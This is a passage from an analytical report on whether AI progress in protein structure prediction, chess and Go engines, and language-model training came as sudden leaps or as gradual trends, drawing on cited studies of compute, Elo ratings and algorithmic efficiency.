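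In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) attribute more of the progress to hardware. They found that computing power explained 87% of the variation in CASP scores, with each tenfold increase adding 6.7 points. But they found computing figures for only five programs in around 200 papers, and had to estimate the first AlphaFold's figure from another program's. The programs that used more computation were also mostly newer and better designed, so the 87% includes much of the effect of better ideas.

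A second test by Thompson and colleagues avoids this problem. They used data from Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers, to measure how much predictions improved when the same program produced more candidate shapes. They report gains of 3% to 8% for each tenfold increase in computation in the text, but the coefficients in their table are much smaller, at 0.3 to 0.8 GDT points. The hardest targets gained least, and on those, more computation without new ideas helped about a twentieth as much as the first analysis suggests.

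Training AlphaFold 2 was also fairly cheap. It took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which Outeiral estimates would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. The many experiments that led to the final design must have cost far more, but a large academic group could have afforded the final run.

The team probably mattered more. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, who brought expertise in machine learning and biology to a single system. In his essay on the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi had argued that academic science was badly organised for this kind of problem, because dozens of small groups competed and were slow to share their methods. A DeepMind team of about ten had overtaken them all. Outeiral recalls that hardly anyone in structural biology was then using deep learning in the modern sense. Most groups fed hand-made co-evolution statistics into a network instead of letting it learn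 what to look for from the sequences.

### Others catch up, and progress slows

DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 only in outline at the 2020 conference. In July 2021 a team led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which processes the sequence, the distances and the three-dimensional positions in three connected tracks. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports accuracy "approaching" AlphaFold 2's. So once people knew that such accuracy was possible and roughly how to reach it, a university team could get close to it within eight months.

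DeepMind published its full method and the code for running AlphaFold 2 in the same month, but did not release the code for training it. OpenFold, an open reproduction by AlQuraishi's group and others, included training code and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Independent designs took longer to catch up. In an automated comparison at the 2022 contest, AlphaFold 2 was still about 11 points ahead of the next best program, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*.

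Scores for single proteins have barely risen since. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found a small improvement between 2020 and 2022 and almost none by 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3. They think most predictions now match the experimental shapes about as closely as experimental error allows. The worst predictions have continued to improve, but the median has little room left to rise.

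Predictions of protein complexes, in which several proteins fit together, improved sharply in 2022. Soon after AlphaFold 2 came out, users had found that they could make it predict pairs of proteins by joining the two sequences with a gap or a flexible linker. DeepMind followed with a version designed for complexes. This gain is best treated as a consequence of AlphaFold 2 rather than a separate leap, because it came from applying the same ideas to a closely related problem.

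Predicting complexes is still far from a solved problem. More than 30% of the targets in 2024 were very difficult, and each team got only about a quarter of these right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize are especially hard to predict, probably because the two have not evolved together and so have no shared pattern of mutations. For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, deep learning did no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is mainly because far fewer RNA shapes are available to learn from.

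Outeiral argues that the whole approach is nearing its limits because it depends on co-evolution. Investment has grown enormously since 2020, but AlphaFold 3 brought only a modest gain and sometimes makes basic physical errors, such as placing atoms on top of each other. For single proteins, the experimental limit is a simpler explanation of the slowdown. Outeiral's argument is stronger for antibodies and drug molecules, where predictions could still improve a lot.

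CASP (2026) described the 2024 results as a possible "performance plateau" and designed the 2026 contest around the remaining weaknesses. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes and antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the most promising result, which suggests further gradual progress. The early reports give rankings rather than scores, so the size of any gain is not yet clear.

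## Chess and Go engines

Chess and Go programs play against other programs and against people, so researchers can measure their progress on a single scale of playing strength. Chess programs improved steadily for decades. Go programs gained about one rank a year until 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional player. DeepMind later applied one method to both games, which helps explain why their histories differ.

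### Elo ratings

The Elo system gives every player a number. If one player's number is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If there are no draws, the stronger player's expected score is their chance of winning. For a lead of 200 points, the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, notes that real players with a 200-point lead score slightly less, under 75%. Players who score more than expected gain points, and those who score less lose them.

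Elo works like a logarithmic scale, because every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so it makes sense to extrapolate ratings as a straight line. A chess grandmaster needs a rating of about 2,500. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, the highest of any human player. Thompson and colleagues give the best program of 2021 a rating of 3,547.

### How chess programs choose a move

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. For decades, programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand. A typical rule gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 to 3.5 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 8.5 to 10 for a queen, then adjusts for factors such as king safety.

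With 35 legal moves in each position, a program that looks ten moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) has to score about 3 quadrillion positions. A method called alpha-beta avoids most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that one move leaves it at least 3 points ahead. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that leaves it only 2 points ahead. It can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they can't make that move any better.

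Regan estimates that alpha-beta reduces the effective number of choices at each step from 35 to about 6, which cuts the ten-move search to 60 million positions. Riskier shortcuts reduce the effective number of choices to below 2, which cuts the search to about a thousand positions. For example, programs search unpromising moves less deeply, and they stop searching a position if it is so good that they could skip a turn and still be winning. These shortcuts occasionally miss something, but the extra depth more than makes up for it.

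### The Swedish list and Rybka 3

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has ratings for programs going back to 1984, based on thousands of games at tournament speed. It tests programs on standard computers but occasionally buys newer ones, so its list reflects progress in both software and hardware. Grace found that the top rating rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, by about 50 points a year.

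At 50 Elo points a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would put a program 500 points above the trend, enough to score about 95% against an opponent on the trend line. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump that large between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was four years ahead of the trend.

That year, the association moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. In the same update, Deep Rybka 3 took the lead from an earlier version of Rybka. Based on the Swedish list alone, either change could account for the whole jump.

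Grace separated the effects of hardware and software in two ways. First, she subtracted 120 points from the jump on the Swedish list, because the average program there gained that much from the new hardware. Second, she checked two other rating lists whose hardware had not changed. Both also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, by roughly the amount left over on the Swedish list. A four-year discontinuity implies a total jump of perhaps 250 to 300 points, which leaves 130 to 180 for Rybka 3, or about three years of normal progress. That is well short of a leap, so Rybka 3 counts as gradual progress.

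Regan instead measured progress by comparing the moves programs chose at major events from 1978 to 2015 with the choices of a strong later engine. This also shows steady progress, which slows towards the end. But the margins of error are often 200 points or more, so the method could easily miss a jump the size of Rybka's.

### Neural networks come to chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. A neural network suggested promising moves and, in place of hand-written scoring, estimated who would win. In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points.

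Critics objected that each side had exactly one minute per move, which wasted Stockfish's skill at managing its time, and that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. DeepMind's 2018 paper reported a fairer match of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move and 32 gigabytes for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, a lead of about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero used four of Google's AI chips and Stockfish used 44 ordinary processor cores, so neither match compared the programs on the same hardware.

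AlphaZero's lead of 50 to 100 Elo points over Stockfish equals one or two years of progress at the long-run rate, so its chess strength counts as gradual progress. Its way of playing was far more unusual than its rating, because it examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers combined a neural network with their existing search. Yu Nasu had designed this type of network for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Since a move changes the position of only one or two pieces, the program can reuse most of its previous calculation instead of starting again.

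Stockfish's developers tested the network by playing the new version against the old one. The new version gained 93 Elo points over 60,000 games with one processor thread and 10 seconds per side, plus a tenth of a second per move. With eight threads and twice as much time, it gained 89 points. Stockfish had been gaining about 80 points a year in similar tests, so the improvement equaled little more than a year of progress and counts as gradual, even though it came from one clear idea.

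### Old programs on new computers, and the reverse

Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs with ten times as much computing power were rated 242 points higher on average, and that computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. Like their figure for protein structure prediction, the 88% includes much of the effect of better software. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a prize of up to $10,000 for experiments that would separate the effects of computing power and software.

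*Measuring hardware overhang* tested Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, on simulated old hardware by limiting it to the number of positions that slower computers could have searched. With the computing power of a 1994 home computer, the program still reached Garry Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, needed 480 special-purpose chips. Better software was therefore worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The 1994 date and the ten-year estimate come from matching old speed benchmarks, so they could be off by a year or two.

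The same writer tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so the gap could not be measured. The writer also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one, which means the software improved by about 54% a year.

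Computers of similar price became about eight times as fast over those years, which gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points. The two versions are 379 points apart on a list that tests many different programs, so hardware closed half the gap. In Stockfish's own tests, which mostly pit one version against another, they are 631 points apart, and hardware closed only 30% of that gap. Ratings from games between versions of one program clearly exaggerate progress. The experiment used only games of 30 seconds or less, so hardware's share could differ at tournament speed.

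### Monte Carlo tree search

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80 in chess. Scoring a position with hand-written rules is also much harder than in chess, because all stones are identical and a stone's value depends on others that may be far away. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little to strengthen Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

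In 2006, Rémi Coulom and others introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which can judge a position without any scoring rules. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. It starts at the current position and follows moves already in its tree, preferring those that have often won or that it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It plays the game to the end from there with quick, partly random moves. This is called a rollout.
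4. It records the result for every move on the path it took through the tree.

When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often. In step 1, a simple version picks the move with the highest value of

wins ÷ tries + √(ln N ÷ tries)

where N is the number of tries for all the moves together. Suppose move A has won 6 of its 10 tries and move B has won 1 of 2. A scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10 and B scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the program tries B. If B loses its next two tries, it drops to 1.06 while A rises to 1.11, and the program returns to A. The formula thus spends most of the time on good moves without giving up too early on the others.

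Extra computing power began to help again, because many processors can run rollouts at the same time. Grace reports that doubling the number of rollouts added roughly 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank with each doubling.

Go ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. One extra stone at the start makes up for a difference of about one rank. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was uneven in the 1990s, when programs with a handicap played strong teenagers for prizes. The smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but three years could also pass without a new record.

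Monte Carlo tree search seems to have continued this trend rather than accelerated it. GNU Go, which used the older methods, was ranked 5 kyu on KGS, a popular online Go server. By 2015, the best programs using the new search were ranked 6 dan. This gain of ten ranks in nine years includes the effects of faster computers and many refinements to the search. The idea was very important for Go and spread to planning and scheduling, but its effect on playing strength was gradual.

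### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two main networks. One of them, the policy network, suggests moves. It learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and correctly predicted the players' next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network from another group.

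AlphaGo's value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge new positions. DeepMind therefore had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each.

The policy network steers AlphaGo's search towards promising moves. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout.

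In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Silver and colleagues write that people had thought even a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

### How far AlphaGo was above the trend

DeepMind also ran a tournament between AlphaGo and other programs. The strongest rival, Crazy Stone, ran on 32 processors and had a rating of 1,929. One rank is about 230 points on this scale, so a trend of one rank a year is about 230 points a year.

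| AlphaGo's hardware | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 processors, 176 graphics chips | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |
| 48 processors, 8 graphics chips | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 |
| 48 processors, 2 graphics chips | 2,738 | 809 | 3.5 |
| 48 processors, 1 graphics chip | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 |

The cluster that played Fan Hui was therefore about five years ahead of the trend, and the extra hardware accounted for only about one of those years. On a single machine, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones and won 77% of the games, which also suggests a lead of four or five ranks. The one-chip result is probably too low, because the program's 40 search threads had to share the chip. None of these versions ran on the same hardware as Crazy Stone, and the table leaves out training, which took 50 graphics chips about a month.

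Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained 84 Elo points a year on the European scale, where a rank is worth only 100 points. AlphaGo's lead is measured on a different scale, so dividing it by 84 gives 14 years, which is much too high. The trend is a more serious uncertainty. If progress had slowed to half a rank a year by 2015, the cluster version would have been just over ten years ahead.

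AlphaGo's victory over Lee looks less surprising when Go programs are measured by human ranks. Computer-go.info treats a top professional as roughly equal to a 9 dan amateur. At one rank a year, programs that were 6 dan in 2015 would have reached 9 dan in about 2018, only two years after AlphaGo did. Experts who expected it to take another decade were predicting slower progress than the trend implied.

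But AlphaGo kept improving very fast. DeepMind's 2017 paper on its successor gives a rating of 3,739 to the version that beat Lee and 4,858 to AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against top professionals around the start of 2017. That put Master almost 13 ranks above Crazy Stone after about 15 months, which is 11 years ahead of the trend. DeepMind rated the later versions largely by playing them against each other, which probably exaggerates the lead. If these ratings exaggerate progress as much as Stockfish's own tests do, Master was about eight and a half years ahead.

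### One idea or several?

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with some of its parts switched off. All four versions ran on the same machine with five seconds per move. This kind of evidence is missing for most SAT and integer programming solvers.

| Parts in use | Rating |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1,457 |
| Rollouts and value network | 2,077 |
| Rollouts and policy network | 2,416 |
| Rollouts and both networks | 2,890 |

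The policy network adds 959 points to the version with only rollouts, and 813 points to the version with rollouts and the value network. It therefore accounts for most of the 2015 version's total gain of 1,433 points (about 57% to 67%), but that version was only four or five years ahead of the trend.

The longer run of progress up to Master was large enough, or nearly large enough, to count as a leap, but it had more than one cause. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, a better network design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The policy network added 800 to 950 points, less than a third of Master's lead over Crazy Stone.

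AlphaGo is therefore best classed as a bundled leap, spread from October 2015 to early 2017, though doubts about the ratings make it a borderline case. "Neural networks guiding a tree search" covers nearly everything DeepMind did, including several inventions that each needed separate work, but someone who regards it as one idea could reasonably call AlphaGo a single-insight leap.

### Cheaper and stronger successors

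AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without human games. It used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and it used no rollouts. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017 (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). AlphaZero then used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi, and won about 60% of its Go games against an early version of AlphaGo Zero.

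The hardware needed to play at this level shrank quickly. AlphaGo used 176 graphics chips against Fan and 48 of Google's AI chips against Lee, while AlphaGo Zero needed only four AI chips in one machine. Training still took a huge amount of computation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that AlphaGo Zero required 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

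Others soon reduced the computation needed for training. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open reproduction of AlphaZero, trained on about 2,000 graphics chips for two weeks. In early 2019, David Wu reported that KataGo had overtaken it after 19 days on no more than 28 chips of the same type, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu removed KataGo's new techniques one at a time and found that none reduced the computation needed by more than a factor of about 1.7, although six of them together reduced it by a factor of about nine.

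There was hardly any earlier trend in training compute, so the tenfold threshold applies, and KataGo passes it as a bundled leap. It is a weak example because the ELF team was trying to reproduce a published method, not to reduce the compute it needed. The first attempt at anything new tends to be inefficient, so a fiftyfold reduction is weaker evidence of progress here than it would be in a mature field.

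### Why Go had a break and chess did not

Attention and money are part of the explanation. Chess was a standard test for AI from the 1950s, and companies such as IBM spent heavily on it long before computers beat the world champion. Grace found that individuals, pairs and university groups still wrote most Go programs in 2013. AlphaGo's paper has 20 authors, and they could use Google's hardware. When a rich company enters a neglected field, it can make several years' worth of progress at once without any new idea.

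Chess programs could always use a faster processor to search deeper, so their play improved steadily as chips did. Go programs could not make good use of the extra speed until 2006, and their neural networks later needed graphics chips, which were of little use to conventional chess programs.

AlphaZero's results suggest that the gains differed between chess and Go mainly because the older methods suited chess better. DeepMind used nearly the same method and the same kind of hardware for both games, but AlphaZero beat the best conventional chess program by only 50 to 100 Elo points. In Go, DeepMind's programs had surpassed the best conventional ones by well over 1,000. Hand-written rules and deep search already worked very well in chess, so a network that could judge positions added little. Nobody had found good rules for judging positions in Go, so the networks helped much more there.

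Chess may also be closer to its limit. Regan points out that if a program can draw against perfect play often enough, no opponent can be rated far above it. A large improvement in understanding might then barely change the rating. In Go, draws are rare and a tiny difference can decide a game, so the same improvement shows up much more clearly in ratings.

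## Language model training

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many forecasts of human-level AI are about their successors. Their history is therefore the most direct evidence on how AI will improve, whereas chess and SAT solving are only analogies. But it is also the shortest history, and the best general index of their abilities starts in 2023. The largest training runs cost far too much for anyone to repeat them with one idea removed, and companies often keep secret how much computation they used.

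### Efficiency at a fixed level of error

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its error on that token is −ln p. The error is 0.69 when p is 50% and 3.0 when p is 5%. The loss is the average error over a long text. It can't fall to zero, because text can't be predicted perfectly.

Loss falls as developers use more computation for training. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less computation to reach a given loss or test score. If an old method takes 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to reach a loss of 3 and a new one takes 10¹⁹, the new one is ten times as efficient. Counting operations instead of seconds removes the effect of faster chips.

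Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this measure to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and set off the boom in neural networks, and they trained later networks only until each was as accurate as AlexNet. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the amount required had halved about every 16 months. Progress was gradual. The largest step was the first, a 4.3-fold gain from GoogLeNet, and each later record was less than three times as efficient as the one before. The 44-fold total is rough, because a smoother schedule for adjusting the networks often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

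AlexNet looks like a better candidate for a leap, but by the years-ahead formula it was only about three years ahead of the trend. The winning error rate at ImageNet was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 16%. AI Impacts also found no ten-year discontinuity, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. AlexNet therefore counts as gradual progress, but the evidence is very thin because the trend is based on only two earlier contests.

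Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated progress from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They began with a standard formula for loss:

L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages each year, and chose the percentages that best fit the data. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

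This method can't detect leaps because it assumes steady growth. It would spread a sudden hundredfold gain evenly over the whole period. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that this second assumption is clearly false and could make the estimate badly wrong.

### From LSTMs to transformers

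In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs to find out which ideas produced the gains. They first took a small modern model and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters, and the method for tracking word order. Most of the newer versions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the gain from the basic design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold.

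The second experiment compared basic designs at different scales. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. The transformer, published by Google researchers in 2017, uses attention to look back at any earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM, a transformer with components from around 2017 and a modern transformer, each in many sizes. They then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computation, C:

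- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the unavoidable error. Ten times as much computation removes about 14% of the LSTM's remaining error and 19% of the transformer's. When the transformer gets ten times as much computation, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24 times as much, to match that improvement. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

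The 2017-style transformer improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the later refinements seem to help by about the same factor at any size.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The gains multiply to about 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (by logarithms) | Grows with scale? |
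|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% | Yes |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | Yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% | Assumed not |

The second row covers how to divide additional computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI advised using most of it for a larger model. With ten times as much computation, their formula makes the model about 5.4 times as large and the training text only 1.9 times as long. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Gundlach and colleagues used the two formulas to calculate the gain from this change, rather than measuring it, and found that it is small at 10²⁰ operations and increases with scale. Ho and colleagues similarly estimated a two- to fourfold gain for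 the largest models of the time. This is well short of tenfold, so the Chinchilla rule counts as gradual progress, as do the smaller refinements.

### Was the transformer a leap?

If one idea accounts for 72% of the progress, one might expect a huge jump in 2017. But much of the gain came later, as budgets grew. According to the fitted curves, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2017 models, and 352 times as efficient by 2023, even with the older rule for choosing model size. (The number field sieve's advantage over the quadratic sieve grew in the same way as the numbers got larger.)

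Efficiency can also seem to improve when nobody has invented anything, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation used in training. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of transformer with about four times as much computation each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, even though it is no more efficient than the previous year's transformer. A smooth curve of algorithmic progress can therefore result from one old idea and increasing computation. Since the advantage is smaller in small tests, researchers without much computing power may fail to notice an important idea.

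The 77-fold gain in 2017 equals about four years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. That rate isn't a fair baseline, because it includes the transformer's own contribution, which they put at about 60-fold. Without that contribution, the gain equals seven or eight years of progress. The transformer is therefore best classed as gradual progress, but it is a borderline case. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that there was little progress apart from the transformer. If there was no real trend before 2017, the tenfold threshold applies instead, and the transformer counts as a single-insight leap.

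All of these figures depend on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, as Epoch AI points out. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930 instead of 3,360. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs at larger scales, where few people have studied them. The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more secure than any particular estimate of how large that advantage is.

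### Better data and newer estimates

Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, argues that most of the gains came from improvements in data, and that progress from 2022 to 2024 otherwise came largely from scaling up. Companies used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily and also use text written by other models. Ho finds Millidge's argument persuasive. GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, have fairly similar designs, so it is hard to see how design changes alone could have made training a million times as efficient, as a tenfold improvement each year would imply.

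In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much better data and better model designs each improved training efficiency. They trained small models on different combinations of published designs and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Because loss on different texts isn't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Both count as gradual progress, and the modest gain from design fits the finding that little after the transformer mattered as much as the transformer itself.

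Data quality may matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, while small ones need carefully selected text. They also point out that many design changes were valuable because they stopped very large training runs from failing. Efficiency measures hardly reflect this benefit, since they cover only the computation a successful run needs.

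Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts the main argument about scale and takes it further. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with scale, reaching 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. The 20-fold gain would pass the tenfold test for a leap, but the two studies disagree too much for either to settle the question, so mixture of experts counts as gradual progress for now.

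Newer estimates of the overall rate vary enormously. The highest is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach each level of ability.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | Small language models, 2019–2025 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | Image recognition, 2012–2019 |
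| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Selected changes, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | Language models, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | All training, including later refinement |
| MIRI | 60× | Matching abilities that other models already had |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. The computation that went into the larger model is usually left out. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. Distillation greatly reduces the computation needed to catch up with the best models, but doesn't by itself produce a better one. Progress at any of these rates could have been smooth or sudden.

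### Reasoning training

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out its reasoning, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model also writes out long reasoning before it answers users. Forethought thinks reasoning models were probably the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

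Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much training computation to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. The estimate is based on a curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models. Results for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

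One idea produced a tenfold gain within a few months, but about half of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from letting the model write more before answering. Epoch AI could separate this effect from that of training because users can switch the longer working on and off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With it on, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much. Training alone therefore produced only about a threefold gain, and the rest required much more computation when the model was used.

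The gain is also small compared with the earlier trend. At 2.8-fold a year, even the full tenfold gain equals just over two years of progress, so reasoning training counts as gradual progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects to measuring reasoning training by efficiency at all, because it let models do new things instead of doing the old ones with less compute. That objection is fair, and it is a reason to check the conclusion against a measure of ability.

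Reasoning training may also have depended on scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and Millidge argues that reasoning training started to work because ordinary models had become good enough. If so, trying it on a much weaker model a few years earlier might have achieved very little. Forethought thinks the benefits of reasoning training probably grow with scale, but nobody has measured this properly.

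### Did any release break the trend?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It reflects everything that makes models better, including extra computation and data. Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models from 2023 to early 2025.

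The table compares four releases with those trends. The first two rows use the slower trend for models without reasoning training, and the last two use the faster one.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend at that date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 0.1 |
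| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 0.4 |

The full version of o1 clearly broke the old trend in December. It scored well above Epoch AI's 90% range for a new model without reasoning training, whose upper end was about 139 at the time. The first reasoning models had still scored within that range.

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is a record, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The score is about five months ahead of the newer trend and at the top of the 90% range, so it could be the start of another acceleration or an unusually good release.

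The faster progress after o1 mattered more than the initial jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several ways of fitting the data and found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as before on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

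It is less certain that reasoning training caused all of this. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, dated the change of pace to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The older trend was also unusually slow at first. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and nearly a year passed before another model beat its score, by a third of a point.

The years-ahead measure does not count a faster trend as a leap, and no release comes close to a leap by this measure. To be ten years ahead of the old trend in September 2024, a model would have had to score about 64 points above it. The whole rise from GPT-4 to the November 2026 record is only 48 points.

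## Surveys of many algorithms and technologies

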